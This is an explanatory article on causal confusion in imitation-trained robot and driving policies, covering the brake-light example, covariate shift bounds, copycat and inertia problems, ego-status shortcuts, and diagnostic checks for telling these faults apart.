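# Diagnosing unexplained behavior in imitation-trained policies through causal confusion analysis

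## How an imitation-trained policy comes to rely on the wrong cue

Imitation learning builds controllers for machines from examples. An expert, usually a person and sometimes a planning program, performs a task many times while a computer records the machine's sensor readings and the expert's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recordings, which is a function that turns the machine's observations into its next action. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars and robot arms, largely because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. The resulting policies can fail through causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanied the expert's actions instead of on the expert's reasons for them.

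The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe the basic method, which is to split the demonstrations into pairs of an observation o and the expert's action a, then adjust the policy π to maximize the sum of log π(a | o) over all the pairs. The same method at larger scale produces vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The formula doesn't include why the expert acted, so any input that helps predict the action lowers the error, whether or not the expert paid attention to it.

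Developers can test a trained policy in two ways. An open-loop test compares the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones without letting it act. The usual measure is held-out loss, the prediction error on expert demonstrations kept out of training. In a closed-loop test the policy acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. Each such attempt is called a rollout. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck* that open-loop tests take few resources and need no simulator. However, the policy never faces the consequences of its own actions in these tests. For safety, developers run most closed-loop tests of driving policies in simulators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the two tests by whether they score the policy in situations the expert got into (open-loop) or situations the policy gets itself into (closed-loop).

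### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, B drives well, but A drives worse despite having more information, because it has learned to brake only when the brake light is on.

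A policy that brakes whenever the light is on can score well, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in 1,000 frames of driving the expert brakes 20 times, for 10 frames each time, with ordinary driving before and after each episode, and that the light in each frame shows whether the expert was braking in the previous frame. The policy is wrong on the first frame of each episode, when the expert is braking but the light is still off, and on the first frame after it, when the expert has stopped braking but the light is still on. That makes 40 errors in 1,000 frames, or 96% accuracy. A policy that never brakes would be 80% accurate. A policy that looks for pedestrians, as it should, but misjudges one frame in twenty would be 95% accurate, slightly worse than the one that follows the light.

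When the rule controls the car, the brake light starts off, so the car does not brake and the light stays off in the next frame. This repeats in every frame, so the car never brakes for a pedestrian. The 20 frames the rule got wrong at the start of each episode were only 2% of the data, but they were the only frames in which the expert made a decision.

The dashboard story is an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observation in standard control tasks and Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that couldn't, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had lower held-out loss than the policy without it but earned less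 reward.

### Causes, cues and interventions

A causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes the problem easier to see. In the graph for imitation, the previous situation and the previous action are on the left. Arrows run from them to all the current inputs, since the pedestrian who stood in the road a moment ago is still there, and the brake that the driver pressed a moment ago has lit the light. Only some of the current inputs have arrows to the expert's action, and these include the pedestrian but not the light.

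An input with an arrow into the expert's action is a cause. The light is a spurious cue: it accompanies the action in the training data without causing it. What ties the two together is the past, which here plays the part of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. The pedestrian made the expert brake a moment ago, which lit the light, and the same pedestrian makes the expert brake now. (Whether this deserves to be called a causal problem at all is in dispute.)

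Separating causes from cues requires an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand, leaving the others as they are, and seeing what changes. Setting x this way is written do(x). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The barometer reading closely tracks the pressure in the boiler, so P(pressure | reading) is sharply peaked around the reading. But if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change, so P(pressure | do(reading)) = P(pressure).

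The brake light behaves like the needle. In the invented data, the expert brakes in 180 of the 200 frames where the light is on and in 20 of the 800 where it is off. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on or off, the expert would still brake for pedestrians in the same 200 of the 1,000 frames.

| How often the brake goes on (invented data) | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, in frames where the light happens to be on or off: P(action \| input) | 90% | 2.5% |
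| Expert, when someone sets the light: P(action \| do(input)) | 20% | 20% |
| The light rule, when someone sets the light | 100% | 0% |

Behavior cloning fits the first row, while safe driving depends on the second. The difference between the second and third rows is the causal confusion. How strongly an input correlates with the expert's action is a poor guide to whether it is a cause. In the MountainCar task, where a car must rock its way up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The planted cue, the previous action, carried 0.654 bits, which was more than one of the two true causes (0.377) and nearly as much as the other (0.707).

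### Where spurious cues come from

Many wrong cues come from feedback. An action leaves traces in what the machine observes next, such as a lit lamp, a change of speed, or a shift between two camera frames. Experts tend to keep doing the same thing, so nearly every trace of the last action predicts the next one. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, name the two best-known cases, the inertia problem and the copycat problem. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that can see its speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that can see its history learns to repeat its last action.

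Feedback cues change their meaning when the policy takes over from the expert. In the demonstrations, a lit brake light was good evidence that the expert had seen a reason to brake, but in a rollout it is evidence only that the policy braked. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the resulting errors delusions, cases in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task, and argues that a policy should treat its own past actions as interventions. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a policy that brakes once by mistake at a yellow traffic light. The mistake becomes part of the next input, and the car keeps braking.

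Other cues arise by accident from how people collected the demonstrations, without any loop. Large robot datasets pool recordings from many separate projects, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the look of the room can reveal the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, one such dataset of more than a million episodes. When told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task from a different part of the dataset. The team then deliberately produced the fault on a real robot by fine-tuning a policy called π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

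*CUPID* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. When tested against that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing the top book to fall. It succeeded in only 44% of these tests.

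Which new data will help depends on where the wrong cue came from. Moving the camera or changing the backdrop breaks a correlation that arose by coincidence during data collection. Another thousand hours of the same expert in the same car will not break a feedback cue, because braking lights the lamp every time. In November 2026, Guo and colleagues still called this whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

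### Why the result puzzles its developers

Held-out loss doesn't reveal that the policy relies on the light. The held-out demonstrations come from the same expert in the same setup as the training data, so the light predicts braking just as well there. Shuffling the data and splitting it again doesn't fix this.

Some open-loop scores are more misleading than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles published results for driving policies tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop measure was the CARLA simulator's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Across seven methods, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with driving score. Smaller errors tended to go with better driving, but seven methods are too few to distinguish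 this from no relation. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks predicted paths for collisions and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight methods, though a few methods ranked differently on the two scores. The methods differ in many ways besides the cues they rely on, so these figures do not measure causal confusion. They do show that a policy can have a small path error and still drive badly, and that some open-loop scores predict driving better than path error does.

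A confused policy may perform a complete, competent action on the wrong occasion, like the robots that reached for the coke can, rather than jitter or wander as people expect a badly trained controller to do. The invented braking data give a clearer example. Suppose the policy outputs probabilities and has learned the first row of the table exactly, so that it brakes with probability 90% if the light is on and 2.5% if it is off. When it drives, it brakes in 20% of frames in the long run, in episodes that last 10 frames on average, just as the expert does. The timing of its braking has nothing to do with pedestrians, but a developer who watched the car's pedal and not the road would find nothing wrong.

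### How small errors grow

Even when a policy doesn't rely on a spurious cue, its mistakes take it into situations the expert never encountered. The difference between the observations in training and those in use is called covariate shift. In most machine learning this shift has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but in imitation learning the policy's own actions cause it.

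*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert, *averaged over the situations the expert visits*. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. T is squared because each of the T steps carries a chance of about ε of a first mistake, and after that mistake the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar, where it can keep failing for all the remaining steps, up to T of them. With invented values of T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100.

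For larger errors, the bound soon stops being informative. The total cost can never exceed T, so the bound T²ε gives no guarantee once ε reaches 1/T. The light rule has an ε of 0.04, so its 96% accuracy does not rule out total failure in any drive longer than 25 frames.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action. DAgger then adds them to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats the process. The policy now trains on the situations it will actually meet, and the bound falls to uTε plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most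 1 and the bound is of order Tε. If one wrong action is unrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and the bound no longer improves on the earlier one. Also, ε now measures error in the situations the policies visit during training, which may be harder than those in the expert's demonstrations.

In the braking example, an engineer using DAgger would let the light rule drive toward pedestrians with the light off, and the expert would label those frames "brake". Adding 200 of these frames to the original 1,000 raises the rule's errors from 40 to 240 and cuts its accuracy from 96% to 80%, so the pedestrian is now a much better predictor of braking than the light.

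DAgger worked in the games that Ross and colleagues tried. In one, they trained a policy to steer a kart on a track floating in space, where any serious error means falling off. Extra laps by the human expert did not help plain behavior cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 frames each.

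Later work has found both better and worse scaling than the T² bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavior cloning's performance gap to the expert can grow only linearly in T. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every time step, and training on the logarithmic loss, the log π(a | o) of the basic recipe. Scaling can be worse than T² when actions are continuous, as most robot actions are (joint angles, for example). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed systems in which small disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Lazzati and colleagues give a worst case of order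 2^T for policies that choose each action from the current observation alone, and show that predicting from somewhat older observations reduces it. These are worst cases, and many cloned robots work. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied expert data limits the errors.

None of these bounds depends on which inputs the policy uses, so drifting off course does not by itself establish that a policy is causally confused. Ross and colleagues also cloned a program that plays Super Mario Bros., and their Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. They attributed this to a gap in the data, since the expert always jumped from well back and no recording showed how to get unstuck. That is plausible, but the policy's inputs also included its last six actions, so a habit of repeating them could have contributed. The distance Mario covered before the clock ran out is not enough to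 distinguish between these two causes.

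## Recognizing the problem in test scores and in behavior

A poor result in a rollout, such as Mario's short distance, shows only that a policy failed. Four other checks are more specific to causal confusion. Three need rollouts, which nearly all the published experiments ran in simulators. The fourth can start from recorded data alone. The original experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used much smaller policies than today's, so it matters whether later work still finds the same symptoms.

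### An extra input improves held-out loss but worsens driving

Giving a policy more information can hurt it in two ways. The policy may overfit by memorizing accidents of its training data, which raises its error on held-out demonstrations. Or it may learn a spurious cue, which lowers the held-out error, because the cue also predicts actions in those demonstrations, but makes the driving worse. To detect a spurious cue, a developer can therefore look for better predictions combined with worse driving.

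In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) found this combination in policies that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies took as input a view of the road ahead and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the sketch also showed the car's own recent path. The team reported held-out loss as "perplexity", which here means the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. Each policy then drove ten times in each of eight places absent from the training data. The game's own driver intervened whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds.

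| Overhead sketch | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the way the car faces, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Same, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North always up, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| Same, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The policies with history predicted the expert better, but they drove roughly half as far between interventions and collided about twice as often or more. The collision figures are noisy (3.38 ± 2.55 without history against 6.49 ± 5.72 with it in the first pair), but the second pair shows the same pattern. The training data already contained recoveries from deliberately added control errors, so a lack of recovery examples is less likely to explain the worse driving.

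The team also added a road map to the sketch. The policies again drove less far between interventions, but their held-out loss rose slightly, from 0.989 to 1.010 in one pair and from 0.969 to 0.975 in the other. The map doesn't produce the symptom, because it made both held-out loss and driving worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the history result to behavior cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues read the same numbers as strong evidence of causal confusion, since a car's recent path reveals what the driver has just done. However, history also contains useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

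De Haan's own experiments were better controlled because each pair of tasks differed only in whether the previous action was planted among the inputs. In the control tasks, the "confounded" version included the previous action, and the "original" version replaced it with random noise so that both networks had the same number of inputs. In the Atari games, the original version was the unaltered screen. The networks had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, so the planted cue is the most likely reason the confounded policies did worse. A developer can run a similar test by replacing a suspect input with noise, retraining, and comparing both held-out loss and driving.

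Recent results on history are more mixed. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For lifting a block, a longer history did not reduce success at any amount of data. For two harder tasks, it lowered success when the policies had half the usual number of demonstrations, but the drop shrank with more data. Network design also mattered, with one common design failing badly in many cases where another performed adequately.

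Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, followed by covariate shift, and note that rigorous work on whether causal confusion affects diffusion policies "remains to be done". Worse performance with a longer history is therefore still a problem, but it is no longer enough by itself to diagnose causal confusion. A developer who sees it should repeat the comparison with more data and another network design, and check whether the held-out loss rose or fell.

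### More demonstrations make the policy worse

More data normally improves a policy or leaves it unchanged, but it can also make the policy worse. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program. They tested each policy on routes with no, moderate and dense traffic, and counted any sizable collision as a failure. In most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours did best, particularly in dense traffic and in towns or weather absent from the training data.

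The main fault they traced to causal confusion was the inertia problem. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer records ten frames a second. The recording gains about 300 frames of standing still and one of setting off, so a policy that never sets off is wrong on only one frame. Low speed therefore predicts no acceleration very well. When the policy is driving and stops for a good reason, its own low speed keeps it stopped.

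Codevilla and colleagues measured this by counting the episodes that failed after the car had stayed still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The percentage of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Their explanation is that ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours add examples of those behaviors faster than they add variety. Adding a branch that predicts the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

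A fall in overall success is weaker evidence than a rise in these standing failures. All the demonstrations came from one town, and the policies reacted better to the car models and colors they had seen most often. This suggests that some of the lost success was ordinary overfitting to data with little variety. Success also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a comparison needs several runs at each amount of data.

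Even the 8-second count can mislead. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) used the same criterion on a simple policy that received the car's speed and previous commands. In new weather, the policy failed this way in 40% of episodes in an empty town, 20% with regular traffic and 22% with dense traffic. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that other vehicles moving off can prompt a stuck car to start, whereas in an empty town the only cue is the traffic light.

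Cultrera and colleagues then built a policy with far fewer such failures and inspected 50 episodes in which it still got stuck at traffic lights. For each, they took the part of the image the network weighted most and searched the training data for the patches the network represented most similarly. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the matches included a red light. In another 18% they included a pedestrian crossing, and in 3% a vehicle. In these cases the car probably stopped because the policy misperceived the scene, which is a vision fault and needs a different remedy. They had already trained this policy to avoid inertia, so perception errors may account for a smaller share of failures in an ordinary policy, but they could still be the reason a car won't restart.

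Guo and colleagues still count the inertia problem as a hazard, but recent work gives less support to the idea that more data makes policies worse. In Agarwal's robot tasks, more demonstrations narrowed the gap between policies with long and short histories. The driving and robot results may differ because extra hours of routine driving add many more red lights, while extra demonstrations of a short robot task may add more of the movements that matter.

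### The policy's actions are too easy to predict from its past actions

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more direct test for the copycat problem. If a policy has learned to repeat itself, its actions should be easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's actions are from the expert's earlier ones.

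The test has four steps:

1. Record trajectories of the expert doing the task, and of the policy doing it by itself.
2. For each set of trajectories, train a small network to predict the action a_t from the nine actions before it, a_{t−1} to a_{t−9}. This network sees no observations at all.
3. Measure its mean squared error on trajectories kept out of its training.
4. Compare the two errors. If the policy's error is lower than the expert's, the policy's actions depend more on its past ones.

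Wen and colleagues ran the test on six simulated robots that had to walk, run, hop or reach. Each policy saw the current observation and the one before it. The policy's error was lower than the expert's in all six tasks, including these five:

| Task (units of error) | Expert | Cloned policy | Expert's error ÷ policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 8.0 |
| Humanoid (10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 38.5 |
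| Walker2d (10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 |
| Reacher (10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.32 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah (10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across tasks. The policies' behavior is consistent with the scores. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah policies never started moving.

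To relate copying to performance, Wen and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio in the last column and plotted it against the policy's reward as a share of the expert's. Tasks with higher ratios tended to have lower relative reward. That supports the idea that copying does harm, but the plot has only six points, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how much the policies copy. (The same paper proposes a training method to stop the copying.)

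The test can give a positive result for reasons other than a policy copying its past actions. A car that never moves has perfectly predictable actions, whether its policy is repeating past actions or mistaking a green light for red. Watching the rollouts helps distinguish these cases. The test can also mislead when an expert's hand shakes, because the shaking makes the expert's actions hard to predict, and a policy that averages it out will seem to be copying its past actions by comparison. To check for this, a developer could compare the policy with one trained on the same data but given only the current observation, since that policy has less access to its past actions.

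Diffusion policies, a newer class, complicate the test further. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated it on three simulated robot-arm tasks, predicting each action from only the previous one. They used the plain ratio of the expert's prediction error to the policy's, so values above 1 indicate copying. Policies trained by ordinary regression scored above 1, as Wen's work would suggest. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, which means their successive actions were less connected than the expert's.

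Yet across six simulated tasks, receiving history clearly lowered the performance of the diffusion policies but not that of the regression policies. The ratio therefore did not identify the policies that history harmed in these experiments. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. Agarwal and colleagues later saw a similar drop with the network design Torne's team had used, and think the design could explain it.

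A high ratio is still a good reason to suspect copying in a policy that outputs one definite action, but a low ratio doesn't rule out copying in a policy that samples its actions at random, because sampling can make the actions harder to predict. A low ratio also doesn't rule out reliance on a cue unrelated to past actions, such as the white background that made a robot arm pull a book the wrong way.

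### The suspect input alone does as well as the full policy

When a developer already suspects an input, a quick check is to train a small network on that input alone and score it on the same held-out data as the full policy. If the scores match, they are not evidence that the full policy uses any other input.

The best-known case concerns *ego status*, driving researchers' term for a vehicle's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. For years, developers compared driving policies on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Each policy predicts where the car will go over the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers and no camera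 images. With only the car's past path, its average error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 m, adding velocity to 0.35 m, and adding a command to turn left, turn right or go straight to 0.29 m. VAD, a planner that used cameras as well as ego status, had an error of 0.37 m.

VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. They call their own network "an impractical toy" because no one could drive a real car without looking at the road.

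In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the small network, because it came from a human driver and might give away the answer. The network still had an error of only 0.35 m. Without ego status, VAD had an error of 1.25 m, and UniAD, another camera-based planner, had an error of 1.03 m. Both did worse than a rule that continues straight at the current speed, which had an error of 0.83 m. The rule does well because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

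A match on held-out data does not prove that the full policy ignores its cameras, since two policies can reach the same score in different ways. Li's team therefore blanked VAD's camera images. The planner could no longer detect any objects, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, the error jumped to 6.16 m. However, a car moving at 10 meters per second covers 30 meters in three seconds, so any good planner would plan a very different path if its speed input were zero. The small effect of blanking the images is better evidence of a shortcut.

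The choice of score also affects the result. Li and colleagues measured how often the predicted paths crossed the edge of the road. Paths from the network without cameras crossed it in 2.93% of cases, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD when those planners also had ego status. Cameras therefore gave some advantage on a score that depends on the surroundings. A developer running this check should use at least one such score.

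The criticized practice has continued despite these findings. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) still describes planners like VAD as evaluated mainly by path error and collision rate on nuScenes. Newer benchmarks are better because NAVSIM scores a predicted path by simulating its consequences, and Bench2Drive has the policy drive in CARLA.

Results on the newer benchmarks are mixed. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, found that setting VAD's input speed to zero cut its NAVSIM score from 81.2 to 51.5 and its closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive from 44.35 to 14.63. As with Li's speed test, some of this drop would occur in any planner given a false speed. By contrast, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, found that removing ego status from a vision-language-action model lowered its NAVSIM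 score by only 0.629 points, from a baseline of about 87. A good NAVSIM score evidently depends much less on ego status than a good nuScenes score did, but this result doesn't show how heavily a policy relies on ego status when it has it.

One large current model does rely heavily on the car's recent motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning a path. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's recent motion changed how far the model planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement. Because some reliance on speed is legitimate, the team also built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into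 it.

The model did no better when it could react as it drove. In 24 scenes reconstructed for closed-loop simulation, adding a stopped vehicle raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five, even though moderate braking would have been enough. The fault was hard to see in recorded driving. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's plans entered the space the object occupied, but most of those objects were cars parked at the curb, and the human driver did not need to brake for them. Cercola and colleagues note that human drivers rarely have to brake for something stationary in their path, so recorded data contain few tests of whether a policy would.

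Reading the model's written reasoning does not solve this problem. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, left its planned path nearly unchanged, although vision and motion history both strongly affected it. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* that the dependence of such models on vision differs between open-loop and closed-loop tests. A check that blanks the cameras should therefore cover both.

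### What each check can and cannot show

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An added input lowers held-out loss and worsens driving | Something in that input stops being a reliable guide once the policy is in control | Chance differences between training runs; small errors that compound in unfamiliar situations |
| More data brings more failures to restart | Low speed has become a cue for staying stopped | A misread traffic light; extra data with little variety |
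| The policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's | The policy repeats itself | An unsteady expert; a policy stuck for another reason |
| One input matches the full policy on held-out data | The test data do not require the other inputs | Easy test data, on which a sound policy would get the same score |

None of the four results identifies which cue the policy relies on. Suppose a car stops at a light and doesn't move again, and its actions are highly predictable from its past ones. Its policy may be relying on the speedometer reading, the last command, or the lack of movement between two camera frames. All three cues carry much the same information and produce the same behavior. If the developer removes the speedometer reading and retrains, the new policy can infer the speed from the video and stay stopped as before.

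## Ruling out other causes of the same failure

A car that stops at a light and never moves again may be relying on a spurious cue, but other faults can cause the same behavior. The car may have drifted into a situation the expert never encountered, or its policy may have been trained on too few demonstrations or with too small a network. The policy may also misread the light, average between several good actions, or lack information the expert had. These faults need different fixes, and some are easy to rule out.

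### Faults that leave traces in the recordings

A network that is too small, or that stopped training too early, makes many errors even on its own training demonstrations. A network trained on too few demonstrations fits them but does much worse on held-out demonstrations. In both cases, a larger network or more demonstrations should improve both the predictions and the driving, whereas with a spurious cue the predictions can improve without the driving improving.

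In the invented braking data, all 40 of the light rule's errors occur in frames where the expert has just started or stopped braking, so these frames are worth scoring separately. A policy that ignores the light and misjudges one frame in twenty at random would get about 38 of those 40 right.

Perception errors depend on how the scene looks, so they should cluster around glare, distance or unusual colors. In a simulator, a developer can make the green light larger and brighter without changing the car's speed or history. If the car then sets off, it was probably misreading the light, although a very clear signal might also outweigh a cue from the car's speed or history. If the policy has a separate perception stage, the developer can run a cleaner test by replacing that stage's output with the simulator's own record of every object and light.

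A policy can also fail by averaging the expert's actions into one that nobody demonstrated. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that minimizes squared error predicts the mean, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. A causally confused policy is more likely to perform a familiar action at the wrong time. To check for averaging, a developer can plot the expert's actions in near-identical situations and look for two clusters with the policy's action between them. Two clusters can also mean that the expert was following a sign outside the camera's view, so the developer also has to check whether either action would have been acceptable. If either would, a policy that can represent several actions, such as a diffusion policy, should fix the problem.

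### Drift without a misleading cue

Diagnosing ordinary covariate shift requires rollouts. If it is the cause, the policy should start well, gradually drift from the expert's path, and fail more often on longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, observed this pattern in simulated robots walking through mazes. They used a causal analysis to exclude misleading inputs, then trained policies on the rest by behavior cloning. With a four-legged robot, cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run took about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, where it took about 700. With a humanoid robot and more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%, though a humanoid is also harder to control. In the large maze, the four-legged robot followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off it and could not get back.

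A developer can separate drift from a spurious cue by restarting the policy from a recorded expert state shortly before the failure. If the policy had only drifted, it should act correctly after the restart, at least for a while. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will fail immediately if it restarts with a pedestrian in front of the car and the light off, even though the expert's recordings contain that situation.

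### The objection that nothing causal is wrong

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion, as de Haan and colleagues described it, is only covariate shift made worse by feedback.

The first is that the supposed confounder is observed. In de Haan's causal graph, the confounder consists of the previous state and action. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the experiments the policy could observe every variable that influenced the expert. By the standard definition there is then no confounding, and P(a | s) = P(a | do(s)), where s is the policy's whole observation.

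This may seem to contradict the brake-light example, where P(brake | light on) was 90% and P(brake | do(light on)) was 20%. Those figures are for the light alone, however. For the whole observation, the 1,000 frames divide like this:

| What the frame shows | Frames | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 180 | Brakes |
| Pedestrian, light off | 20 | Brakes |
| No pedestrian, light on | 20 | Doesn't brake |
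| No pedestrian, light off | 780 | Doesn't brake |

Once the pedestrian is known, the light makes no difference, whether it came on by itself or a mechanic wired it. The premise holds.

The second premise is that behavior cloning recovers the expert from unlimited data covering every state. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) prove the related result that a policy with all of the expert's inputs can always match the expert's performance. All four combinations occur in the braking data, so a network that sees pedestrians perfectly can reach zero errors, while the light rule cannot.

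Spencer and colleagues conclude that the problem must come from finite data, a limited model, or both. The policy's few errors are concentrated in situations where a predictive feature misleads it, and feedback then makes those situations common. In the example, the only evidence against the light rule is the 40 frames in the two middle rows of the table. A smaller dataset might contain almost no such frames.

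A limited model can be harder to fix than limited data. Suppose the network's pedestrian detector is wrong in one frame in twenty, at random. Following the detector alone gives 50 errors in 1,000 frames, and following the light alone gives 40. The best available rule is to brake only when the detector reports a pedestrian and the light is on, which gives 30. A policy that follows this rule never brakes when it drives, for the same reason as the light rule. Training on ten million more frames from the same expert would produce the same rule.

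### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. The bounds below reuse T (steps), ε (error rate on the expert's states) and u (the most that one wrong action can add to the cost), and add C, the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert did.

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit every state the policy reaches? | Extra cost of behavior cloning |
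|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required by their definition | Goes to zero as data drives ε to zero |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, so C is finite | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | Can grow as T²ε |

The light rule illustrates the middle bound. A pedestrian with the light off appears in 2% of the expert's frames. Under the light rule, the light is never on, so if pedestrians still appear in 20% of frames, this combination also makes up 20% of frames, and C is 20% / 2% = 10. With u = 1 and ε = 0.04, the bound for a 100-frame drive is 100 × 10 × 1 × 0.04 = 40 wrong frames. The actual number is 20. The T²ε bound would be 400, which is useless because it exceeds the number of frames.

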